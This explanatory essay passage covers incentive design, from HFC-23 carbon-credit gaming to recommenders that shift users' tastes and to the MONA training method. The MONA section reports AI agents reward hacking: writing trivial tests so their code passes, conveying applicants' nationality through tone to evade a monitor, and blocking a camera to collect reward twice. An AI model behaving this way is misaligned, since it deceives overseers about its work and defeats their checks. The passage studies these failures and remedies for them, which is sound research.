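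The Changshu Haike plant in China could earn credits up to a ratio of 1.64 per cent, its lowest past ratio. After it had used up its credits for the year, it ran at an average of 1.1 per cent for five months while making a normal amount of HCFC-22. The ratio rose again when credits became available. The difference of 0.54 percentage points was worth about 63 credits, or €630, per tonne of HCFC-22. Going above 1.64 per cent would have wasted raw materials without earning more credits, so running at the limit was most profitable. CDM Watch found that most plants ran at or just above their limits, although their ratios had varied much more before the scheme.

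Another plant made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit, then cut production or shut down. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its new crediting year. The UN panel counted twelve plants that stopped at their production limit (like the plant in the first row of the table), six that went beyond it (like the plant in the second row) and two that stayed below it. CDM Watch suggests that these two may not have noticed the incentive, or may not have wanted to act on it.

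The evidence on waste ratios is thinner than the evidence on production, because it includes only two monitoring periods, at two plants, in which no credits were available. The panel noted that the ratio also depends on how hard a plant is running and how old its catalyst is, and that plants have an ordinary reason to lower it, since making HFC-23 wastes fluorine. It called for further investigation. But an ageing catalyst does not explain why a factory would shut down when its credits ran out and reopen on the day it could earn more.

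The panel also thought that the extra HCFC-22 might have displaced production elsewhere. In that case, total production of the refrigerant would not have risen, but older plants with high waste ratios would have kept business that newer, cleaner ones could have taken. The World Bank, which had invested in HFC-23 credits, defended the crediting rules in a Q&A on its website, according to the campaign group EIA (2010).

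A later study by the research institute Resources for the Future was more favourable to the scheme. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, some plants had received too many credits because they had raised production in the baseline years, while others had received too few. The two effects may have cancelled out. The panel had also noted that some plants destroyed gas above their limits for no payment. If the study is right, the scheme did little harm to the climate overall, but only because some plants destroyed gas without being paid for it. That result gives no reason to think that the other plants lacked an incentive to make extra gas.

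### What happened when the limits were removed

Russia had its own emissions limit, so its factories earned credits through a separate mechanism called Joint Implementation. Two sites, KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and HaloPolymer in Perm, made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), a gas that insulates electrical equipment and has twice the warming effect of HFC-23. They could earn credits by destroying waste SF₆ and the HFC-23 from HCFC-22 production.

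In 2008 and 2009, two of the three projects at these sites followed the CDM rules, including the limits. In June 2011 they switched to a method without limits and applied it retroactively from the start of 2010. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared the plants' waste before and after the change in a 2015 paper in *Nature Climate Change*. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises the results. From the second quarter of 2011, generation of both waste gases rose abruptly to levels never seen before. The third project, which began later and never had any limits, also generated more waste than in the past. Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that 28 to 33 million credits were excess, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without limits.

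Most of the increase came from higher waste ratios rather than higher production. That makes commercial sense, because a plant could make more HFC-23 per tonne of HCFC-22 without having to find buyers for more HCFC-22. With credits at €10, each extra kilogram of HFC-23 was worth €117.

This is stronger evidence than the Chinese ratios, because the increase coincided with a change in the rules at several plants, but it does not establish what the operators intended. The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying that researchers could not prove fraud, only point to the facts. In some periods, two of the projects also reported burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, which is impossible, and their auditor did not object. Some of the extra gas may therefore have existed only on paper. That would be a false report, closer to the robot that closes its eyes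 than to the one that tips over the bucket, but the buyers' extra emissions would be just as real.

Joint Implementation had a safeguard that the CDM lacked. A host country had to cancel one of its own emission allowances for each credit it issued, so issuing worthless credits should have forced it to cut emissions elsewhere. But about 95 per cent of these credits came from countries that had far more allowances than they needed, and those countries could cancel surplus allowances without making any extra cuts.

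### From credits to a duty to destroy

The CDM's Board suspended its HFC-23 rules in 2010, and CDM Watch (2011) describes a proposal to lower the maximum waste ratio from 3 per cent to either 1.4 or 1 per cent. UNFCCC's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* sets the maximum at 1 per cent and bases the production limit on a three-year average instead of the plant's highest past output. If the plant in the example had made 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tonnes in those years, its limit would fall to 8,000 tonnes, and its extra production would fall from 4,000 tonnes to 2,000. It would still make those 2,000 tonnes, because credits at a ratio of 1 per cent bring in €1,170 per tonne, which more than covers the €500 loss and the cost of destroying the gas.

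The draft also tied the baseline to the plant's best performance. If a plant's ratio dropped to 0.8 per cent for a month, 0.8 per cent became the most it could claim from the next reporting period onward. At €10 per credit, that month would reduce its later income by €234 for every tonne of HCFC-22 that earned credits. When a project renewed its crediting period, the lowest monthly average at any registered plant could become the new maximum. The rule stops a plant from profiting by letting its ratio drift back up, but it also gives the operator a reason to avoid testing how low the ratio could go.

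Under another provision, a plant could claim a ratio of 1.2 per cent if it also destroyed enough HFC-23 from newer production lines on the same site, without earning credits for that gas. Those lines had to have started before 2011, so that nobody would build one just to have more gas to destroy.

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred companies in the EU's emissions trading system from using HFC-23 credits from 1 January 2013, with a transitional period until 30 April for emissions from 2012. The regulation is dated 7 June 2011, the same month the Russian projects dropped their limits. One of the European Commission's reasons for the ban was its concern that high returns encouraged plants to make as much HCFC-22 as the crediting rules allowed.

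A ban on credits removes the reason to make extra gas, but it also removes the payment for destroying the gas that plants produce anyway. The Commission argued that the plants' past earnings should be enough to pay for destruction. They probably were, at €90 per tonne of HCFC-22, but the firms may still prefer to keep the money.

Wara preferred a fund like the one that pays developing countries for the cost of reducing emissions under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. If a fund pays only what destruction costs, a plant gains nothing by having more gas to destroy. A government can also require plants to destroy the gas at their own expense. A plant then loses about €3 on every kilogram of HFC-23, which gives it a small reason to produce less.

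The credit scheme made laws requiring plants to destroy HFC-23 less attractive to governments. Under the draft rules, a plant could not earn credits if the law already required it to destroy all its HFC-23, so passing such a law would have ended a large source of income for a country's own industry. Factories in rich countries had reduced their emissions without these credits. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2015) estimates that American emissions of HFC-23 fell from 22 kilograms per tonne of HCFC-22 in 1990 to 7.7 in 2006.

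The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, agreed in 2016, now directly requires the countries that have joined it to destroy HFC-23 from these factories as far as practicable. In the United States, producers must also report their HFC-23 emissions, according to a copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile that was current in February 2026.

A duty to destroy the gas gives a plant no reason to make more of it, but the plant can save money by secretly venting what it has. Regulators therefore need to check what plants report, and one way is to measure how much HFC-23 is in the air. Some HFC-23 also forms in the air when other fluorocarbons break down, but EFCTC, a European industry body, estimates this at less than 215 tonnes a year. By Wara's figures, plants in the developing world were generating about 7,100 tonnes a year in 2005, so it would be hard to attribute venting on anything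 like that scale to atmospheric chemistry.

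## The recommender that changes its users' tastes

The HFC-23 plants made extra gas because somebody paid them to destroy it, so most of the proposed remedies tried to remove that gain. But some harms persist without it. A recommender system, a program that chooses articles or videos for its users, can change what people like through what it shows them. The change may help the system, because people with narrow tastes are easier to predict, but it can also happen when the system gains nothing.

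Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, simulated a recommender that can change its users' tastes. Suppose a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can improve by learning more about its users or by changing them so that they are easier to predict. In the second case it resembles the robot that tips over the bucket, because it creates a want and then gets clicks by satisfying it. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. Such a change can be good, as when a collision warning prevents the predicted crash.

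### How the simulated users change

The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives and the recommender picks an article to show them. Users who like what they see come back more often, so the mix of users shifts towards their type. Showing an article also raises that user type's interest in the article's topic. Krueger and colleagues based this rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim more readily if they have seen it before.

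Let $W_x$ be the list of user type $x$'s interests in the ten topics. Showing topic $a$ adds a small amount $\alpha$ to the interest in that topic, and the simulation then rescales the list so that the squares of the ten interests sum to 1:

$$W_x \leftarrow \frac{W_x + \alpha\, e_a}{\lVert W_x + \alpha\, e_a \rVert}$$

Here $e_a$ is 1 for topic $a$ and 0 for the others, and $\alpha$ is 0.003. Because of the rescaling, an increase for one topic lowers the rest.

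Showing a topic once barely changes a user's interests, but the effect accumulates. A user type that is equally interested in all ten topics has an interest of about 0.32 in each. If the recommender shows this type the same topic 500 times, the formula raises the interest in that topic to about 0.95 and lowers the other nine to about 0.10. In the version of the simulation Farquhar and colleagues later used, the interest is also the probability of a click, so the recommender's success rate with these users would triple.

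### A gain that training can hide or reveal

Whether a recommender learns to exploit this depends on how it is trained. In the simulation, ordinary training adjusts the recommender after each click so that it would have predicted that click better, without accounting for how today's article will affect next week's readers. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it is present in the environment but the learner behaves as if it were absent.

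They found that population-based training can reveal the incentive. Several recommenders learn side by side, each with its own copy of the user population, and at regular intervals copies of the best fifth replace the worst fifth. Each recommender still learns from one click at a time, but selection favours those whose earlier choices have made their current users easy to predict.

A simple game isolates the effect. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did in the previous round.

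| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the present reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that maximizes only the present reward should always defect, and agents with ordinary training did. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection, although each agent's learning rule still didn't account for future rewards. Cooperation is the unwanted behaviour because the designers want a learner that doesn't give up present reward to change its environment for later gain.

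Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by context swapping, which moves every agent to a different copy of the environment after each step. An agent that cooperates passes the benefit to whichever agent arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps it survive selection. Context swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level seen in ordinary training, except in small populations with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

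In the recommender simulation, population-based training improved accuracy, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, users of a single type usually made up almost the whole user base. The extra change appeared only in recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Less accurate ones caused less change than recommenders with ordinary training, perhaps because they couldn't yet identify which choices would be worth repeating.

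The simulation is weak evidence about real news sites. Krueger and colleagues call it extremely crude, and they built the shift in tastes into it. They tested whether changing the training method, while keeping the same measure of success, makes the shift larger.

### Taking users' tastes out of the score

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test a path-specific objective (PSO). They treated users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may win loyalty by being good but shouldn't try to change what people like. They ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps, with ten recommendations per step, and repeated this with 100 random seeds.

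The PSO altered only the score that decides which recommenders to copy. The new score counted the clicks users would have given if the recommender had not influenced their tastes, instead of the clicks they gave with their present tastes. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three of their baselines: a fixed state with the original tastes, a policy baseline that recommends random articles, and a state baseline in which each type's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step.

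For the users who saw one topic 500 times, the ordinary score would be about 0.95. Calculated from their original tastes, it would be 0.32, the same as for a recommender that had rotated through all ten topics. Selection based on original tastes would therefore neither favor nor penalize the recommender that narrowed its users' tastes.

All three versions reduced the drift in tastes by similar amounts, though the one that simulated random recommendations worked marginally better. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and each version added less than 15 per cent to the training time. Users' loyalty changed as much as it had without the PSO, as Farquhar and colleagues intended. Some designers might object to that change, because a recommender can also raise its accuracy by serving predictable users well and letting the others leave.

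But users' tastes still drifted, because ordinary training continued between selections and rewarded the recommender for showing people what they already liked. Each showing makes them like it more, so an accurate recommender narrows its users' tastes as a by-product. Farquhar and colleagues call this environment unstable because behavior that does not aim at users' tastes changes them anyway.

Even random recommendations caused some drift. Under the update rule, they pull a user type towards an equal interest in every topic, with about a third of the force of one constantly repeated topic. So no way of recommending articles in this world is neutral, and the users in the baseline have also changed, but in a different direction.

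Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the drift was harmful, because they did not claim to know what people's tastes ought to become. They therefore had no corrected return like the one that penalized the push in the ice-cream example. A smaller drift isn't necessarily better. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them, and that people should remain free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

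Context swapping did worse. Krueger and colleagues had already found that it did not significantly change the drift when combined with population-based training, and they thought it unsuitable here because the copies of the user population diverge. Farquhar and colleagues found less drift at first, because moving between environments slowed learning. Later, the variety of users made the recommenders more accurate, so they repeated the right topics more often and tastes drifted further than with no remedy.

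### Cats, pandas and side effects

Koen Holtman gave a small example of both results in a comment on Armstrong and Gorman's post *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021). A website plans a sequence of five posts, and the user sees the next one only after clicking its link. Users click on a cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a panda post with probability 0.4, but doing so makes them so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post.

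The website can expect 0.97 clicks from five cat posts and 0.4 × 5 = 2 from five panda posts, so an ordinary click-maximizer shows pandas. If the score holds users' tastes at their original level, every panda post counts as having a probability of 0.4, and the five panda posts score only 0.66. The recommender then shows cats and gives up about one click per user. Holtman describes this as a kind of short-sightedness, because the recommender does too little to change the user's opinion to get the most clicks.

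Now suppose users click on the first panda post with probability 0.55. With tastes held fixed, five panda posts score 1.16 and five cat posts still score 0.97. The recommender shows pandas because users already prefer them, but these are also the posts that change users most. More than half become devoted to pandas, as they would under the ordinary objective, though their devotion adds nothing to the recommender's score.

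Holtman adds that a recommender can choose only among the posts it has. If all of them change people's opinions, it will change opinions no matter how it calculates its score.

Carey introduces a concept for such cases, the impact incentive. Let $W$ be a variable, $\pi'$ a baseline policy, $\delta$ a measure of distance and $c$ a positive threshold. There is an impact incentive on $W$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi$, some setting $\varepsilon$ of the background variables gives

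$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\big(W^{\pi}(\varepsilon),\, W^{\pi'}(\varepsilon)\big)\big] > c$$

$W^{\pi}$ is the value that $W$ takes when the agent follows $\pi$. The definition is met when acting optimally makes $W$ differ from the baseline by more than $c$, whether or not the difference helps the agent.

In the panda example, let $W$ be 1 if the user has become devoted to pandas and 0 otherwise, and let the baseline policy show only cats. When the probability for the first panda post is 0.55, the optimal policy makes $W$ equal 1 for every user who clicks, while the baseline leaves it at 0. There is an impact incentive on the user's tastes for any threshold below 1, but there is no instrumental control incentive (ICI), because the user's real tastes do not affect the score.

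The graphical test for an impact incentive is that both $W$ and a utility node are downstream of the decision. They may lie on separate branches, whereas an ICI needs a path that runs through $W$ to the utility. (The thesis words the definition itself as if $W$ could not be downstream of the decision, but this must be a slip, because the theorem that follows requires it to be.)

The proof is short. If $W$ is not downstream of the decision, every policy gives it the same value. If no utility is downstream of the decision, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an optimal policy need not change $W$ from its baseline value. Conversely, in any graph that passes the test, Carey can let both $W$ and the utility copy a decision that is either 0 or 1. Every optimal policy then makes $W$ equal to 1, while a baseline that always chooses 0 makes it 0.

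A path-specific objective that holds tastes fixed removes the recommender's instrumental control incentive but not its actual influence on users. A designer who wants to limit changes in users' tastes has to penalize them, or have the recommender choose from posts that change people less. A penalty can also cover outside threats to users' tastes, such as Carey's example of extreme content from politically motivated creators, which the recommender ought to hold back. But a penalty needs a baseline for what people should like, a judgement Farquhar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

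As with the actor and its critic, whether an influence is a goal or a side effect also depends on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey points out that an influence shown as a side effect in one diagram may be just as finely tuned to the objective as an influence shown as an ICI in another diagram of the same program.

### When an approved variable carries the blocked information

Armstrong and Gorman describe a failure that no diagram of the objective would reveal. Carey and colleagues had designed a recommender that chooses posts by predicting what users would have clicked if their opinions had not changed. This design is a path-specific objective with a fixed state. Armstrong and Gorman apply it to a mobile game that makes money by selling weapons to its players.

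The game chooses an opponent for each new player. It can raise sales by matching the player with somebody more skilled who carries an expensive weapon, a method Armstrong and Gorman take from a patent. The new player loses, blames the difference in weapons, and buys a similar weapon. To prevent this, the designer holds the player's ranking of the weapons, $R$, at its original value $R_0$ when calculating expected sales. The match can still affect sales through what the player learns about the game, $K$.

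Suppose the game sells a plain longsword for 5 and a flaming sword for 20. They are equally good, and the player knows this at first. Losing to either sword teaches the player that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same after both matches and only the ranking differs. The system can learn from its data that players who rank the two swords equally buy the cheaper one. With the ranking held at $R_0$, both matches therefore score 5, and the system has no reason to arrange the manipulative one.

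Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flaming sword with a flaming mace. The mace is still no better than the longsword, but a player has to handle it differently. Losing to a mace makes maces look superior and also teaches the player how to use one.

| Opponent carries | Player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | sword | equal | 5 |
| flaming mace | mace | mace is better | 20 |
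| flaming mace, ranking held fixed | mace | equal | never observed |

The score depends on the last row, and nobody in the data is in that position. A model that attributes the extra spending to the ranking predicts 5 for that row, while one that attributes it to the player's new skill with a mace predicts 20. Both models fit every observation, but with the second, the system matches new players against maces just as it would have without the PSO.

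Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another:

$$I(R;K) = \sum_{r,k} P(r,k)\,\log_2 \frac{P(r,k)}{P(r)\,P(k)}$$

If the system tries both opponents equally often, $I(R;K)$ is 0 in the sword case, because $K$ never varies. In the mace case it is 1 bit, because knowing either variable is enough to infer the other. Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem is general. If an action raises sales by changing the ranking, then whatever else usually accompanies that action will also predict high sales. Holding the ranking fixed may weaken this correlation, but there is no general reason to expect it to disappear.

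More data helps only if it includes the missing combination, and the people who supply it may be unusual. Suppose that five of 1,000 players who lose to a mace still rank the weapons equally. Three of them are artists who spend 20 each because the mace looks good, and the other two spend 5 each. The five spend an average of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14. Since 14 is more than 5, the system would match everybody against maces because of what three artists bought.

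An experiment could determine the score if the designer could teach players to use a mace without changing their opinion of it, for example by giving lessons and stating plainly that the longsword is just as good. In the spill example with a single rating, no experiment could tell the two worlds apart. The game's problem is easier as long as skill and ranking are separate effects of the match. But if learning to use the mace makes the player admire it, skill affects spending through both an approved route and a blocked one. Skill is then a recanting witness, and experiments cannot determine the score.

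Holtman objected that the designer could hold the player's new knowledge fixed as well as the ranking. That removes the proxy, but the match affects spending in other ways. For example, an opponent who steals everything a player owns forces that player to buy replacements. Each further route the designer blocks makes the system less able to raise sales, and Holtman observed that choosing opponents at random would achieve the same result more easily.

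He also doubted that a real recommender could infer its users' original opinions. It has few clicks from any one person, so it pools data from many users, which makes it hard to recover how their opinions differed before and after a post. Carey and colleagues had suggested learning from only one post per user, which would avoid this difficulty but leave much less data. Carey is more hopeful in his thesis, which cites later work by Carroll and colleagues. They infer people's changing opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour, under certain assumptions.

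Carey and colleagues replied beneath the post that a variable without a control incentive isn't necessarily safe, because an agent may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically related. They meant the concept to capture only what an agent would influence as a step towards its goal, which is why Everitt and colleagues had added the word "instrumental" to its name.

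The rejoinder was that the reply understates the danger, because an agent in this position can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The reply is right about the definition, since with the correct functions the diagram has no path from the ranking to the score, and the mace does not change that. But the rejoinder describes a more serious threat than the panda posts. A recommender that shows popular pandas changes its users only to the extent that popular posts happen to be persuasive. A system that wrongly treats skill as the cause of spending will search all possible opponents for the one that raises sales most, and so will tend to find the most manipulative. Stability offers little protection here, because it means only that a variable can withstand accidental influence, not that it can withstand a search for whatever changes it.

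Krueger and colleagues saw a learner pick up a misleading correlation even in the game of cooperating and defecting. It estimated the value of each action by averaging the immediate rewards that had followed it. An agent that keeps defecting gets −0.5 each time, because its previous action was also a defection, while one that keeps cooperating gets 0. The averages can therefore make cooperating look as good as defecting, although defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent mostly cooperated, even though its objective gave it no incentive to invest in the future. This happened only from a particular starting point, and context swapping prevented it.

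### By-products and proxies in repair

A repair robot can cause the same two kinds of trouble. Suppose a household becomes careless because the robot cleans so reliably, and accidental spills rise from 10 to 20 in 100 rounds. The household can score the robot as if its own carelessness had not changed, so that the robot gains nothing from the extra spills. The robot still earns a net 8 for cleaning each spill in front of it, so it cleans them all and the household stays careless.

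Adding the loss of 4 for every spill would not change this. If the score counts the net reward for cleaning the original 10 spills and the loss for all 20, a robot that cleans scores 80 − 80 = 0. A robot that never cleans scores −40, because the household stays careful and has 10 spills. The robot should go on cleaning, since the household values each remedy at 10. The household can check that a good robot is worth the extra spills because it has put a number on the harm of a spill, but nobody has a comparable number for a change in someone's tastes.

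A proxy can restore the bounty for a spill that the robot causes. Suppose the household has cut the route from the spill to the bounty, but trains a model to predict the reward from cleaning. The model's inputs are whether there is a spill and whether the bucket is on its side. The household leaves the route from the bucket's position open because the robot sometimes has good reasons to move the bucket.

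| Spill? | Bucket on its side? | Net reward from cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes, from the pipe | no | 8 |
| yes, from the bucket | yes | 8 |
| no | yes | never observed |

The score for tipping over the bucket combines an overturned bucket with the spill that would have happened if the robot had waited. In nine rounds out of ten there would have been no spill, which gives the combination in the last row. A model that has learned "a spill means 8" predicts 0 for that row, so tipping scores −1 − 4 + 0.8 = −4.2 on average. A model that has learned "a spill or an overturned bucket means 8" fits the data equally well but predicts 8 for that row. Tipping then scores −1 − 4 + 8 = 3, the same as under the ordinary objective, while waiting scores 0.4.

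Carey and colleagues' warning about proxies concerns a designer who rewards the wrong variable. The household rewards the right variable, but the model has learned a mistaken sign of it. The household could supply the missing case by tipping over an empty bucket in a few trial rounds. As long as the loss and the bounty are separate, it could also avoid using the model by training the step-1 decision on only the robot's costs and the loss. That option isn't available for the mobile game, because its designer wants the choice of opponent to raise sales by every route except one.

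## Language-model agents trained over many steps

The household could train the robot's first decision without the bounty because it knew which step the bounty belonged to. A designer who trains a language model to write software knows much less about what the agent might do, and nobody could draw a full causal graph of its possible actions. But the designer does know the order in which the agent acts and receives rewards, and *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) bases its training method on that order alone. Sebastian Farquhar, the first author of the paper on path-specific objectives (PSOs), led the work at Google DeepMind, and it appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

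### Scoring each step by itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours an action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ according to its immediate reward plus everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards:

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

MONA drops the sum and puts a judgement in its place:

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a written rule or another model. Training goes as follows.

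1. The agent takes an action, such as writing a piece of code.
2. The designer gives whatever reward the action earns immediately.
3. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually came of it, and adds the approval.
4. The training makes actions with a high total more likely. Rewards from later steps do not count towards this action.

An agent trained this way can still take steps that only help much later, because the overseer approves of steps that look useful, but the overseer has to foresee that they will help.

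*MONA* explains the effect with a causal influence diagram. Under ordinary training, a directed path leads from the action through later states to every later reward, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive (ICI) on all of those states and rewards. Under MONA, the later rewards are not utility nodes for this action, so the paths through later states no longer lead to any utility. The immediate reward and the approval are still utility nodes, so the agent has an ICI on the approval. It would gain, for example, by making a human rater believe that a useless action will turn out well.

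Unlike the PSOs of Farquhar and colleagues, MONA does not need a default action or an estimate of what would have happened under it, because it cuts every route through later reward, including routes a designer would have liked to keep. In a match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. *MONA* acknowledges that its method would probably never have produced that move, since no overseer would have approved of it.

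### Three tests against ordinary training

*MONA* defines a multi-step reward hack as an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps to earn the reward. Tipping over a bucket and then mopping the floor fits this definition. In none of the paper's three tests does the agent cause harm and then repair it, but in each, an early step earns its real reward through a later one. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

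In the programming test, a small Google model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a problem in plain English and wrote ten test cases for it. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its score was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that a program could pass them without solving the problem. The length penalty increased the incentive to do this. At 0.002 points per character, a 500-character program lost 1 point and a 100-character program lost 0.2, so tests that a very short program could pass raised the agent's score by up to 0.8.

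The ordinary agent's measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. This held across ten runs of each method. The setup is somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without that instruction, the model was already so good at these problems that training could barely improve it.

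The second test used invented loan applications. The agent first rewrote an application, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewrite. The researchers labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random, and then made every applicant with a final label of "accept" Welsh and the rest English. The agent could therefore match 70 per cent of the labels by judging the finances, or all of them by using nationality. A monitor penalised the agent for mentioning nationality in the rewrite.

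The ordinary agent hardly ever triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and nothing else, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA agent reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the swap did not affect its performance. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the ordinary agent for mentioning nationality, but it still conveyed it through tone instead. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

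The third test, *Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the run as soon as it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera's view and push in two boxes. A run lasted at most 50 steps, so the step penalty could not exceed 0.5, which is less than the reward for a second box. Blocking the camera therefore increased the total reward whenever there was time to push in both boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the figures for a neural network from the data released with the original paper.

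| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

These are the original results repackaged, so they do not count as an independent repetition.

The paper also describes a fourth test that didn't work. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, and in some runs one of them used its opening bid to signal how much it could pay, but they always drifted back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Training can thus fail to produce a multi-step strategy even when it is more profitable. The researchers blame their learning setup, which had to handle two learners and long runs.

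### A bounty that comes too late

In the original spill example, tipping over the bucket is worth 7 and waiting is worth 0.8 under ordinary training, because the net 8 for mopping counts towards the decision whether to tip. MONA counts the 8 only towards the mopping. At step 1, the robot's score is −1 for tipping or 0 for waiting, plus the overseer's approval of that action, so it tips the bucket only if the overseer rates tipping more than 1 point above waiting.

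Whether that happens depends on what the overseer bases the approval on. The figures below apply the method to the spill example and do not come from the paper.

| What the approval reflects | Tip over the bucket | Wait | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1 | 0 | waits |
| the damage of 4 that a spill does | −1 − 4 = −5 | −0.4 | waits |
| the reward the robot will go on to earn | −1 + 8 = 7 | 0.8 | tips it over |

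The last row amounts to ordinary training. *MONA* proves that if the approval equals the later reward that an optimal agent would collect, the method finds an optimal policy for the original reward. The paper presents this as evidence that short-sighted training need not make an agent worse at its task. But with a repair bounty, the optimal policy for the original reward is to cause the spill, so under this approval the method would find that policy.

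With no approval, the robot only stops gaining from the spill, so it would still knock over the bucket to avoid a detour and let a faulty pipe burst. An overseer who knows how much harm a spill does would prevent both, but only if they also know about the bucket and the pipe.

Suppose a programming agent is rewarded for every bug it fixes, and it writes new code in one step and fixes whatever is broken in the next. Ordinary training credits the reward for the fixes to everything the agent did beforehand, including writing the careless code that made them necessary. MONA credits that reward only to the fixing step, and rewards the writing step according to a reviewer's assessment of the code when the agent submits it.

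### How the outcome gets back in

Showing the overseer what an action leads to can make it better informed, but it can also bring back the behavior that oversight was meant to prevent. *MONA* tested this on the loan applications. A frozen copy of an agent made the decision on each rewrite, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The agent soon learned to put the applicant's nationality into the tone again, because it could still exploit the frozen decision-maker's response to tone even though it could no longer coordinate with its own future self.

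The actor trained by a critic had the same problem, because the critic had learned its scores from later rewards. Approval based on outcomes likewise looks like an independent judgement in the diagram, but it reflects the later bounty.

The paper therefore ranks ways of producing the approval by how much they depend on outcomes. At the safe end, the overseer imagines finishing the task and approves only steps that would help. This is very restrictive, so the researchers expect that the overseer should often instead predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues the task. At the unsafe end, the overseer plays out the whole task and uses the final reward as the approval, which amounts to ordinary training.

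Letting someone more capable make the prediction falls in between. The overseer could set up a prediction market, in which traders bet on how well the agent will do. In the loan example, traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the approval without the overseer learning why. A market on a repair robot's earnings would fail the same way, since anyone who saw the robot tip over a bucket would bet that it would earn a bounty.

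Approval doesn't have to be perfect. When the researchers added random noise to it in *Camera Dropbox*, they could still find a setting that produced the intended behaviour. But with more noise the agent needed to look further ahead, which brought it closer to discovering the trick with the camera.

Heath tried replacing the exact approval with a learned one, calculated as one model's estimate of how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour minus another's estimate of how likely it was to lead to hacking. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely finishes anything will rarely hack. This kind of overseer also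 has to learn to recognise hacking, which MONA was attractive for avoiding.

### Inside a single step, and past the overseer

MONA does not stop an agent from causing harm and repairing it within one scored step. If the robot tips over the bucket and mops the floor before it is scored, the step is still worth 7 and waiting is still worth 0.8. Similarly, a programming agent that receives one reward per submission, based on the number of bugs it fixed, could add a bug and remove it in the same submission. As in the bicycle example, the designer can prevent this by rewarding the net change instead of the number of fixes, since the program is no better after the submission than before.

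*MONA* describes a single-step trick in its own programming test, where the agent can look up the expected answers in the tests and list them in the program it writes. The paper advises designers to make each step no longer than an overseer can judge accurately. The hope is that single-step tricks are easier to spot, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The paper adds that a safe step for a very capable agent might have to be extremely short.

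A designer can also have training count the rewards of the next few steps. Looking $M$ steps ahead makes an agent more capable, but training then again rewards any harm that the agent can cause and repair within $M$ steps. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to earn 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. But a short horizon isn't always safer. The paper also points out that a short-sighted agent may set up a hack by accident, because the set-up brings some immediate gain, and then exploit it. A robot that knocks over the bucket to avoid a detour is in this position when it reaches the puddle.

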